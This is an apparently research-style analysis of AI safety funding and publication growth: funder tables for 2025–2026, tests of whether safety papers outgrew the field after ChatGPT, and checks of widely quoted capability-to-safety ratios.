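The digest of grantmakers lists eleven funders, which together gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 one. The largest rows for 2026 rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
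|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | The funder's own expectation |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from $130 million granted so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 | A plan mentioned in a job advertisement |
| SFF | 35 | 30 | Middle of a planned range of $20 million to $40 million |
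| Six smaller funders | 29 | About 60 | Mostly plans and rough guesses |

The digest's compiler extrapolated the 2026 figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which together make up $600 million, a third of that year's total. Longview's published total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase to estimate the full year assumes that a donor adviser's money arrives evenly, which it often doesn't. Replacing the two estimates with the money already moved, about $177 million for Longview and $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, would lower the 2026 total to about $1.5 billion.

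Some money is counted twice in the total. Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, draws on Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, who also provide or distribute money counted in other rows. The compiler thinks such overlaps make little difference. Even if every dollar from these five smaller funders were a duplicate, the 2026 total would fall by only about 2%.

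A larger overlap is possible between the totals for Coefficient Giving and Longview. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 donors who give to AI safety and points some of them to Longview's pooled funds. If both organisations count the same donation as money they directed, adding their totals would count it twice. Neither publishes enough detail to check whether this happens.

Safety grants from the wider group of funders roughly kept pace with AI investment between 2024 and 2025, and may have gained a little. The all-funder rows show grants growing fivefold, from $111 million to about $550 million, but most of that jump comes from the change of source. Using Coefficient Giving's own commitments in both years, and removing the US government and company programmes that appear only in the 2024 tally, gives about $193 million for 2024 and $505 million for 2025. Up to $30 million should be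 added for 2024 because that tally omits Longview, whose 2024 total was less than half of its $60 million for 2025. With these corrections, grants were 0.13% to 0.15% of AI investment in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025.

### What 2026 is likely to show

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned in a letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September, the funder expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, almost three times the 2025 total. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. August's total is a poor basis for an annual estimate, since a few very large grants can dominate a single month. The funder's largest safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving.

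Quid's yearly series ends with 2025, so it has no investment total for 2026. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion that year, safety funding as a percentage of private AI investment would fall only if investment exceeded about $980 billion, 2.85 times the 2025 total. If investment grew by 127.5% again, it would reach about $784 billion, and the percentage would be 0.13%.

The best broad spending figure for 2026 so far is the four big cloud companies' planned capital expenditure of roughly $725 billion, up from $410 billion. As a share of that spending, Coefficient Giving's commitments would rise from 0.086% to 0.138%. The main table uses a different denominator, so these percentages don't belong in it, but they move in the same direction. Unless private investment almost triples, 2026 will probably be the first year since 2024 in which the largest safety funder's commitments grow faster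 than private investment.

### Government money

Public funding should be listed separately because governments pay for AI safety through research councils and state institutes as well as grants. Announced totals also often cover several years or include other kinds of AI research.

| Programme | Amount | How much counts as safety money |
|---|---|---|
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce, announced April 2023 | £100 million (about $125 million) | Most of it, spread over several years |
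| US National Science Foundation's safety research programme, 2023 and 2024 | $20 million | $15 million, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million |
| UK centres for doctoral training in AI, announced 2022 | £117 million (about $150 million) | Only the part for responsible and trustworthy AI |

The taskforce later became the UK's AI Security Institute. Its original £100 million was also meant for international coordination and work on regulation. If the whole sum were counted in 2023, the British government would have given more to safety that year than Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund combined. Spread over four years, it would come to about $31 million a year. Adding half of the American programme's public money would bring the total to roughly $39 million a year, about half of what the three funds gave in 2023. The institute's actual yearly budget, where the accounts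 are available, would be a better figure than this average.

Money for the American programme can also be counted twice. McAleese's 2024 total includes $10 million for the programme as well as all of Open Philanthropy's grants, although Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the programme's cost. The duplication is at most a few million dollars in a total of $111 million. In a table of government funding alone, counting the programme's full cost would overstate the government's contribution by a third.

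Government budgets for AI safety should be compared with government spending on AI, not with private investment. That spending includes research grants, computing centres and state investment funds such as China's guidance funds.

### Whether grants and investment belong in one fraction

There is a good case against dividing grants by investment. Investors buy part of a company hoping to sell it for more, while a grant pays for work that nobody expects to make a profit. Investment also pays for much besides research, so a ratio of 0.10% doesn't mean that 0.10% of AI research is about safety. A company could triple its funding for a new product without changing what researchers do.

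The fraction also leaves out the safety work that investors pay for. Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round in 2025, all of which counts as AI investment, although some of it pays for safety researchers. McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture spent about $32 million a year on safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the size of each safety team by its pay and roughly doubled the result to cover overheads. Adding the $32 million to the grants for 2023 would raise the total by 40%. The companies' safety teams have grown since then, so the omission matters more now.

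Universities are even harder to include. McAleese's estimates for academic safety work that effective altruist funders don't support range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending mainly on which research he counts, with a best guess of about $1 million. Unpaid and underpaid work is also missing. In its 2019 estimates, 80,000 Hours valued the labour of about 430 committed people working on AI at $43 million, slightly more than that year's $40 million of grants. It warned that the labour figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

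A single deal can change the direction of the result. Without OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, private investment in 2025 would have been about $305 billion, and Coefficient Giving's commitments as a share of private investment would have risen from 0.111% to 0.115% instead of falling to 0.102%. Removing the largest deal from only one year isn't fair, but a trend that depends on one deal is weak evidence about anyone's priorities.

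Philanthropic grants are worth comparing with AI investment because safety organizations and AI companies compete for people and chips. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can attract top researchers. It also loses potential staff to safety jobs at AI companies that can pay millions of dollars a year. When investment drives up the price of researchers and chips, a grant of the same size buys less safety work. A safety charity that doubled its budget in 2025 may not have been able to hire twice as many people, partly because of the investment boom.

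The wealth that AI creates also links investment to grants. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and the OpenAI Foundation, which makes grants, is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. If AI companies' investors and staff give away part of their gains several years later, grants will rise after investment does. Grants could then be a low percentage of investment during a boom partly because of this delay, and a high percentage after a crash because of gifts from fortunes made earlier.

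Grants as a percentage of AI investment are useful for showing scale, and for comparing years when one funder uses the same definition throughout. They are a poor measure of safety's share of AI research. Safety's share of the funder's own budget better reflects donors' priorities. AI safety made up about 12% of all Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2024, on McAleese's count of its public database. The $351 million granted for AI safety in 2025 was about a third of the just over $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed that year. The two figures differ somewhat in scope, but not enough to explain the whole rise.

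Safety grants are more comparable to a company's research spending than to its fundraising. Coefficient Giving, the world's largest safety funder, made grant commitments for 2025 equal to about 4% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent that year on computing for research and development. Those commitments cover grantees' staff and offices as well as computing.

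## Testing whether jumps after milestones outran the whole field

Safety papers, grants and staff numbers all grew in the years after ChatGPT, but so did nearly everything else in AI. The amount of safety work equals the size of the field times safety's share of it, so safety's growth factor is the field's growth factor times the share's. Safety therefore outgrew the field only if its share rose.

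Logarithms turn that multiplication into an addition, which makes the two parts easier to compare:

log growth of safety = log growth of the field + log growth of safety's share

Log growth here means the natural logarithm of the growth factor. It is 0 if nothing changes, 0.69 for a doubling and −0.69 for a halving.

### The calculation for one year

In the conference tracker, safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, or 3.7 times as many. All accepted papers rose from 6,619 to 8,905, or 1.35 times as many. In log terms, safety papers grew by 1.30 and all papers by 0.30, so safety's share of accepted papers grew by 1.00, or 2.7-fold.

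The constant-share counterfactual is the number of safety papers there would have been in 2024 if safety had kept its 2023 share of the field. Multiplying the 101 safety papers of 2023 by the field's growth factor of 1.35 gives about 136. The other 234 safety papers of 2024 are excess growth, which the field's growth doesn't account for.

Growth of the whole field accounts for 23% of the increase when measured in logs (0.30 of 1.30), but 13% when measured in papers (35 of 269). The figures differ because about 60 of the extra papers required both a larger field and a higher safety share. The constant-share counterfactual counts all 60 as excess growth, so it slightly overstates what safety gained by itself.

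### Every year since 2019

| Years | Safety papers at a constant share | Actual safety papers | Log growth of safety | From the field | From the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 12 | 26 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 2020–2021 | 33 | 31 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| 2021–2022 | 33 | 48 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 2022–2023 | 64 | 101 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 2023–2024 | 136 | 370 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
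| 2024–2025 | 509 | 744 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 2025–2026 | 728 | 999 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The last row covers only ICLR and ICML, and is based on the assumption that safety's share at those two conferences in 2025 was the same as at all three.

Safety outgrew the field in every year except 2021, the first full year after GPT-3, when it fell two papers short of matching the field's growth. That gap is too small to show whether safety's share fell. If yearly counts vary by chance as counts of rare things usually do, the share could have fallen by two fifths that year or risen by more than half. With the same allowance for chance, the share rose between 2.2-fold and 3.4-fold from 2023 to 2024, so chance alone doesn't explain that jump. The rise the year before was between 1.1-fold and 2.2-fold.

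Safety had about 235 excess papers in both 2024 and 2025, but the log growth in its share fell from 1.00 to 0.38 because the 2025 excess came on top of a much larger base. Log growth is the better measure for deciding whether a year was unusual.

A second count gives nearly the same result for the main jump. *Whose Safety?* counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, while the total number of papers at its ten venues grew 1.35-fold. If safety's share had stayed constant, there would have been about 216 safety papers in 2024, so the share rose about 2.7-fold.

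The constant-share counterfactual assumes that safety's share would have stayed constant without the milestone, but the share was already rising. A straight line fitted to the logs of the tracker's shares for 2019 to 2022 gives growth of about 36% a year. At that rate, there would have been roughly 165 safety papers in 2024. Excluding 2019, when the count was tiny, lowers the estimate to about 108. Both estimates are far below the actual 370, so the earlier trend explains little of the jump.

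### Deadlines and the delay between an event and a paper

A conference paper carries the year of the conference, but its authors finished it months earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a date that *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023) also gives. The deadlines around those two dates show how mixed the papers of 2023 were:

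| Conference | Deadline for full papers | Timing | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | Late September 2022 | Before both releases | 1,573 |
| ICML 2023 | Late January 2023 | Two months after ChatGPT, before GPT-4 | 1,828 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Mid-May 2023 | Two months after GPT-4 | 3,218 |
| ICLR 2024 | Late September 2023 | Ten months after ChatGPT, six after GPT-4 | 2,260 |
| ICML 2024 | Early February 2024 | Fourteen months after ChatGPT | 2,610 |
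| NeurIPS 2024 | Late May 2024 | Eighteen months after ChatGPT | 4,034 |

ICML 2023 had the first deadline after ChatGPT's release, and NeurIPS 2023 had the first after GPT-4's. About a quarter of the 2023 papers were finished before ChatGPT existed, and another quarter were finished within eight weeks of its release. The jump came in 2024, the first year in which all the papers could take both releases into account, so its timing fits an effect of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or both.

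Rejection adds to the delay. These conferences turn down most submissions, and many authors revise their paper and try the next conference. A paper on jailbreaks that was begun in January 2023, rejected by NeurIPS that year and accepted by the next conference would appear in the 2024 count. Some of the growth in 2025 could likewise be a late response to events of 2023.

Other before-and-after studies face this problem. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) treats articles published from 2023 on as post-ChatGPT, but warns that some of them may have been written or accepted before its release. Journals usually take longer to publish than conferences, so the choice of cut-off year matters even more for them.

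Anyone could use the tracker's published labels to sort the papers by submission deadline instead of by year. If ChatGPT set off the jump, safety's share at ICLR 2023 should be similar to its 2022 share, and the rise should start at ICML or NeurIPS 2023.

### Milestones that the paper counts can and cannot test

No published work allows this test for the warnings of 2014–2015 or AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. The tracker starts in 2019. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in safety research from 2015 onwards. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found increasing growth since 2016 and assumed that the spread of deep learning (the use of large neural networks) was part of the reason. Neither paper compared its yearly counts with a total for AI as a whole, which was growing by about 9% a year over the longer period. The test would require applying one of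 these search methods to both safety and AI as a whole, year by year from about 2012.

Farquhar's early budget estimates allow a rough test using spending. Safety spending doubled from $3.3 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016, while corporate AI investment grew 1.33-fold. If safety spending had grown at the same rate as investment, it would have reached $4.4 million. But part of the 2016 money came from grants that Elon Musk paid for in 2015, so AlphaGo can't have caused all of the excess.

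The effect of GPT-3 can be tested in principle, since OpenAI presented it at the end of May 2020, about a week before the NeurIPS deadline. The first full year of papers after it was 2021, and safety's share didn't rise that year. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, or a slow one that arrived in 2022.

In the same table, safety's share doubled between 2019 and 2020, the second largest rise in the series, as the number of safety papers went from nine to 26. Nearly all the 2020 papers were finished before GPT-3. A study looking for the effect of a 2019 milestone could easily have mistaken this rise for evidence.

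The effect of reasoning models is harder to test than that of ChatGPT. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, less than three weeks before the ICLR 2025 deadline, so 2026 is the first full year of papers after it. Safety's share grew 1.46-fold in 2025 and 1.37-fold in 2026, which shows no acceleration. But because safety was still gaining share from the earlier jump, these figures can't show how much it would have grown without reasoning models.

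With a broad definition of safety, the published figures can't show whether safety research outgrew AI research after a particular milestone, because ETO's *ai safety* page gives only overall growth between 2019 and 2024, a period that includes GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Safety articles grew faster than AI articles over those years in all nine countries compared earlier.

### People

McAleese counted 277 technical safety FTEs in 2022 and 604 in 2025. There is no matching count of AI researchers for both years, so comparing safety's growth with the field's requires assuming a growth rate for the field. If the number of AI researchers grew by 30% a year, safety would have needed 609 FTEs in 2025 to keep the same share of the field, almost exactly the actual figure. At 20% a year, it would have needed 479, so the actual count was 125 higher. At 40%, it would have needed 760, so the actual count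 was 156 lower.

All of these rates are plausible, so the people test is inconclusive. McAleese's yearly series doesn't help, because it assumes flat staff numbers and so can't show any hiring by existing organisations after ChatGPT.

### Grants

Grants allow a better test than headcounts, and they show no jump like the one in papers:

| Years | Series | Actual change ($ million) | Final year at a constant fraction of private AI investment ($ million) |
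|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Open Philanthropy, technical safety, outside count | 62.1 to 43.4 | 57 |
| 2023–2024 | Open Philanthropy, McAleese's count | 46 to 63.6 | 67 |
| 2024–2025 | Coefficient Giving's own commitments | 168 to 351 | 382 |

The grants fell short of the counterfactual in all three periods, though only narrowly in the second and third. The surge that the largest funder expects for 2026 may be a delayed response to ChatGPT.

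The FTX Future Fund also collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so even perfect data on grants couldn't separate the effects of the two events on donors.

### Safety compared with language-model papers

Excess growth shows that safety outgrew the whole field, but not that a milestone was the cause. FTX's bankruptcy, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause and the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce all came within six months, so their effects are hard to separate. A comparison group can at least rule out some causes, by testing whether safety grew faster than research that the suspected cause affected in the same way, or research that it didn't affect.

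The most obvious alternative explanation for a jump in safety's share of machine learning papers is a general shift towards language models. Narrow safety research is now mostly about them, so such a shift would raise safety's share even if researchers cared no more about safety than before. Safety papers should therefore be compared with papers on language models.

Two studies count language-model papers by year. For *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), Xia, Zhu and colleagues had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences. They found 2,027 papers related to language models in 2022, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) searched for keywords in papers from the three conferences in the tracker, plus ACL (language processing) and CVPR (computer vision).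 It found fewer than 340 language-model papers in every year up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

| Years | Growth in safety papers (tracker) | Growth in language-model papers | Safety's growth relative to language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold (Xia and colleagues) | 1.1 |
| 2022–2023 | 2.1-fold | At least 2.8-fold (*Topical Phase Transitions*) | At most 0.8 |
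| 2023–2024 | 3.7-fold | 1.8-fold (Xia and colleagues) | 2.0 |
| 2023–2025 | 7.4-fold | 3.9-fold (*Topical Phase Transitions*) | 1.9 |
| 2022–2025 | 15.5-fold | At least 10.9-fold (*Topical Phase Transitions*) | At most 1.4 |

In 2023, safety research at best kept pace with language-model research, and by the keyword count it fell behind. In 2024, it grew twice as fast. If safety papers had only matched the language-model growth that Xia and colleagues found, there would have been 186 in 2024 instead of the actual 370. If safety had kept a constant share of the field, there would have been 136. The rush to language models therefore explains 50 of that year's 234 excess papers, or about a fifth.

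The gain of a fifth is uncertain because the venues don't match. Xia and colleagues include conferences on robotics, software engineering and theory. They say that language-model papers made up around 20% of those at the main machine learning conferences by 2024, which would be about 1,780 at the tracker's three. If there had been only about 490 a year earlier, or 7% of accepted papers, safety would have gained nothing on them. If the three conferences had published the same share of all language-model papers in both years, the 2023 number would have been nearer 960, and safety's gain would again have been twofold. A count of language-model papers at the same three conferences would settle the question.

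Whether safety outgrew generative AI can depend on how safety is defined. In *Brainrot*'s broad count, safety grew more slowly than generative AI between 2022 and 2025. But under the tracker's narrow definition, safety papers grew 15.5-fold, while *Brainrot*'s generative AI papers grew about tenfold.

*LLLMs* (2025) comes closest to making this comparison directly. It covers about 50,000 papers on language models, from language-processing venues and arXiv, and sorts those that discuss the models' limitations by topic. Among the arXiv papers, the share about security risks such as jailbreaks rose by 163% in 2023, and the share about difficulty aligning models with human values rose by 102%. Both topics therefore grew faster than language-model papers as a whole.

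*LLLMs* warns that such a rise may only reflect general growth in research on limitations. Among papers about limitations, security rose from about 9% to 11%, and alignment rose to around 18% by 2025. Both increases are statistically significant but much smaller than that rise. Papers on bias and fairness fell from a peak of nearly 25% of the limitations papers to about 13%. Much of the attention to safety topics after ChatGPT therefore seems to have come with a wider interest in what language models get wrong, including reasoning errors and made-up facts.

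### Safety compared with ethics

Ethics research is a good second comparison group because it also studies harm from AI and should benefit from any general rise in public worry. *Whose Safety?* counted ethics and safety papers at the same venues. Measured in logs, the growth of those venues between 2020 and 2025 accounts for about 80% of the growth in ethics papers and 29% of the growth in safety papers.

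*Whose Safety?* gives only a range for ethics' share of papers during the jump, 5% to 7%. Even if that share had risen from its 2020 level to 7% in the single year 2023–2024, it would have grown about 1.5-fold, compared with 2.7-fold for safety's share. General interest in AI's harms therefore can't explain most of safety's excess growth.

Ethics did less well outside its own conferences, making up 4.2% of papers at machine learning and language-processing venues in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety. Newcomers who wanted to work on harms at those venues mostly chose safety.

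The safety and ethics groups overlap, though, and a comparison group should be unaffected by changes in the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences, and 609 matched both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published a mix. If some of them moved from ethics to safety after 2022, each move enlarged the safety group and shrank the ethics group, so the gap between the two overstates how many new people safety attracted.

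*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* compares two groups of authors who all had access to the chatbot. It therefore treats the difference between the groups as a difference in how they changed, not as ChatGPT's effect. The same limit applies to safety and ethics, since no group was entirely unexposed to ChatGPT.

### Other explanations for the excess

The tracker covers machine learning conferences, and language researchers have been moving to them. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) followed active researchers in language processing and found that the share of their papers at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% to 31% by 2025, while the share at the main language processing venues fell from about 80% to 63%. If they brought safety papers with them, safety's share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS could rise without any change in what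 people study.

*Whose Safety?* covers ten venues, including three language-processing conferences, so a paper is counted whether it appears at ACL or ICLR. Safety's share across these venues rose 2.7-fold in 2024, the same as in the tracker. Migration between conferences therefore explains very little of the jump, although it could still affect comparisons of single venues.

Authors may have begun to relabel ordinary work as safety research. If they had added only a passing mention of safety, more papers should have failed the step in *Whose Safety?* that checks whether safety is a main goal. The paper instead found that safety papers focused more on the topic as their number grew. This is weak evidence against relabelling, because the check uses only titles and abstracts. A better check would use the papers that both projects class as reliability research. If their share fell in the year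 that safety's share rose, some of the growth was probably relabelling.

Demand for safer products gives companies a reason to fund safety research, since a chatbot they sell needs to follow instructions and resist abuse. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while interest in bias has waned, and it attributes this shift to commercial incentives. Delaney and colleagues note that some research on safe development makes systems both safer and more capable, which gives companies another reason to fund it.

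If product demand drove the growth, topics that help products should have grown fastest, and they roughly did. In *Whose Safety?*, work on attacking, restricting and testing models grew from about six papers in 2020 to about 770 in 2025. But interpretability and related work, which is less useful to product teams, also grew about 22-fold, from 19 papers to 417, which is more than seven times the growth of the venues. Product demand probably explains part of safety's growth beyond that of the venues, and much of the shift in topics.

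**New funding.** Money for safety research grew no faster than AI investment in the years when safety papers jumped, and most safety papers have no visible link to dedicated safety organisations or funders. A grant also takes a year or more to turn into a paper. The surge in grants in 2025 and 2026 came too late to explain the jump in 2024, but it could well produce excess growth from 2026 onwards.

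**Concern about risk.** The open letters and warnings of 2023 may have persuaded researchers that the problem was serious. If so, research on the topics closest to catastrophe should have grown, but it is still rare at the main conferences. *Whose Safety?* also found that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm. Concern might still have contributed to growth indirectly, by making safety a respectable subject for a doctoral thesis. Paper counts can't show that, but a survey asking researchers why they chose their topics could.

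### A stronger design

Research on other effects of generative AI offers two methods that would improve on the simple test. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) fitted several kinds of trend to 2010–2018, kept the one that best predicted 2019–2022, and extended it to 2023–2025. It then repeated the analysis with false cut-off years of 2017, 2019 and 2020. If the method had also found a break at a false cut-off, the break after 2022 would be less credible. Safety papers need the same check, as their doubling in 2020 shows.

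*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) estimates how many new entries the mathematics section of a preprint archive would have had in 2026 if it had followed a weighted mix of other sections. It uses seasonally adjusted monthly log counts, with the weights fitted to 2018–2025. For AI safety, the comparison could be a mix of machine learning topics such as graph networks, robotics and fairness, weighted to follow safety's growth up to late 2022.

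Conference papers are a poor fit for this design. Before ChatGPT, the three conferences together accepted between 9 and 48 safety papers a year, and almost any mix of topics could match a series that short and uneven. Preprints would be better because there are more of them and each has an exact date that doesn't depend on a deadline or review. Monthly counts of safety preprints and all AI preprints since about 2015 would cover AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT with a single method.

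## Checking the ratios quoted in public debate

People who argue about AI safety in public usually quote a ratio of capability work to safety work rather than a percentage. The best-known ratios run from 30 to 1 (a safety share of 3.2%) to 2,000 to 1 (0.05%). Some count people and others count money or papers, and those who repeat them often don't say which.

### A check in four steps

1. **Find the first statement.** Look for the earliest dated version by the person who gets the credit, and read the sentences around it. Retellings tend to lose the units.
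2. **Recover both halves and the date.** Work out what the speaker counted on each side, where each number came from and which year it describes.
3. **Recompute.** Divide the larger number by the smaller one. To turn "n to 1" into a share, divide 1 by n + 1.
4. **Update.** Replace both numbers with recent ones for the same year, under the same definitions. If only one of them has a newer value, quote the old ratio with its date.

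Recomputing a ratio is enough to catch some errors. One wiki page states that spending on capabilities exceeds spending on safety by 10,000 to 1, but it lists $100 billion for capabilities and $250 million to $400 million for safety, a ratio of between 250 and 400 to 1. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require safety spending of only $10 million, which is about what Farquhar forecast for 2017. An editor may have updated the dollar amounts and left an old ratio in place. Anyone who copies the headline number quotes a ratio 25 to 40 times higher than the page's own figures support.

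### 300 alignment researchers against 100,000

The most quoted ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's blog post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (29 March 2023). He estimated that there were plausibly 100,000 machine learning capabilities researchers, compared with 300 alignment researchers. That is 333 to 1, which he rounded to about 300 to 1.

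*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* took the 300 from a then-recent post that estimated the number of full-time technical safety researchers, and called it plausible "if we're counting generously". It matches McAleese's count of September 2022. The 100,000 was the essay's own guess, extrapolated from the 30,000 people who attended ICML in 2021, when the virtual format inflated attendance. ICML had 8,000 attendees in 2025. Scaling that up by the same factor, 100,000 to 30,000, would give about 27,000 researchers, or roughly 90 for each of the 300 safety researchers.

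Aschenbrenner's explanation describes the 100,000 as everyone working on machine learning or AI, but his summary calls them capabilities researchers, a smaller group.

Updating both sides of the ratio to 2025 gives about 880 to 1, using Stanford HAI's count of AI authors and inventors and McAleese's count of technical safety FTEs outside China. If the average author spends a quarter of the year on AI research, the ratio falls to about 220 to 1. "Hundreds to one" is therefore still a fair description for technical safety work in the narrow sense, although Aschenbrenner's method of reaching it was weak. Updating only the safety count and keeping his 100,000 would give 166 to 1. The imbalance would then seem to have halved since 2023, but only because nobody had recounted the larger group.

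He gave a second comparison that people quote less often. OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising systems smarter than people, had about seven researchers in a company of about 400. That is about 57 to 1, but this compares one safety team with the entire staff, including people who did no research.

### The 30-to-1 gap

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*. They described a "30 to one gap" between the people who build AI systems or do "gain of function research" on them and the people who work on safety. Biologists use "gain of function" for experiments that give a microbe new and possibly dangerous abilities.

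They gave no source for the number, so the check can't go past the second step. The podcast notes for the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), from two weeks later, mention only a shortage of safety researchers.

With 300 safety researchers, a ratio of 30 to 1 implies 9,000 people on the other side, which is believable if it counts only those who build the most advanced models. With 100,000 people on the other side, it implies about 3,300 safety researchers, far above the estimates of the time. The ratio could therefore have been right for frontier developers in early 2023, but nobody has counted them. Aschenbrenner published a ratio ten times as large less than three weeks after the talk, so a writer that month could have chosen either a cautious figure or a dramatic one.

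### Russell's spending comparisons

The largest ratio in common use is attributed to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast interview with Harris from April 2026, credits Russell with the claim that $1 goes towards making AI safe for every $2,000 spent on making it more powerful. This version is third-hand, because Shortform paraphrases Harris, who was quoting Russell, and it gives neither the year nor the two amounts spent.

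Several pairs of published figures come close to the ratio:

| Money for AI | Money for safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025: $345 billion | Eleven funders, 2025: about $550 million | 630 to 1 |
| Private investment, 2025: $345 billion | Coefficient Giving, 2025: $351 million | 980 to 1 |
| Corporate investment, 2025: $582 billion | Coefficient Giving, 2025: $351 million | 1,660 to 1 |
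| Corporate investment, 2024: $253 billion | McAleese's total for 2024: $111 million | 2,280 to 1 |
| Four cloud companies' planned capital expenditure, 2026: $725 billion | Coefficient Giving, 2025: $351 million | 2,070 to 1 |

The ratio in the last row reaches 2,000 to 1 only because it combines figures from two different years. With the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, it would be 725 to 1.

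A ratio of about 2,000 to 1 is therefore defensible as a comparison of total AI investment with philanthropic grants in 2024. The podcast summary's wording is too broad, because investment pays for much besides research, and grants exclude companies' own safety work. Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in the one week it has reported, a ratio of about 16 to 1 between other research and safety.

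In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell also compared a forecast of £3 trillion of AI investment by 2028 with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $26 billion in today's money. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 115, but the first is in pounds and the second is in dollars. At $1.30 to the pound, the ratio is 150 to 1. It compares a forecast for an entire industry with the final cost of one government project, and it measures the scale of AI, not safety.

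### 1% to 3% of publications

The best-documented of the widely quoted figures is an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety. It comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper cites Toner and Acharya's brief and ETO's online almanac, as it stood in February 2024, but does not explain how the range was derived from the two.

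ETO's worldwide figure at the time was 2%, and its counts imply about 2.5%, which supports the range. The share differs greatly between countries. Semafor reported ETO's finding that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 were on safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. It also noted that CSET, the centre to which ETO belongs, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy funds safety research and may benefit from a finding that the field is small, but ETO publishes enough of its counts for outsiders to recalculate the percentages.

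The range covers safety in the broad sense, which made up about 3% of AI papers in 2019–2024 according to ETO's counts, at the top of the range. Narrow safety work is probably below 1% of all AI papers, although it reached 8.3% of papers at the leading machine learning conferences in 2026.

### Hinton's 99% and 1%

People often quote Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and co-author of the *Science* paper, as saying that 99% of the effort goes into making AI more capable and 1% into making it safe. Whether this can be checked depends on what the percentages refer to, which the short version doesn't specify.

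If Hinton's figures refer to people, 1% is at the top of the plausible range for technical safety researchers worldwide. It is too low for safety publications, broadly defined, and well below safety's 6% share of Anthropic's research compute. It is about ten times Coefficient Giving's grants as a percentage of private investment. Both of his numbers are round, and he was probably expressing a judgement about imbalance. Anyone who needs a statistic to accompany his remark can use the estimate that safety makes up 1% to 3% of publications, which has references.

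### The demand for a third

People who quote a ratio usually go on to argue that safety's share is too low. The best-known target is a third. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and Western countries, have made the same demand.

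The third is defined broadly, covering oversight, robustness, interpretability, bias reduction, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against attacks that use AI. A company could count a good deal of existing work towards it. The paper describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but this is true only if capabilities research also takes about a third and something else, such as product development, takes the rest. If capabilities research took everything else, it would still get twice as much as safety. The paper gives no calculation to support the choice of a third.

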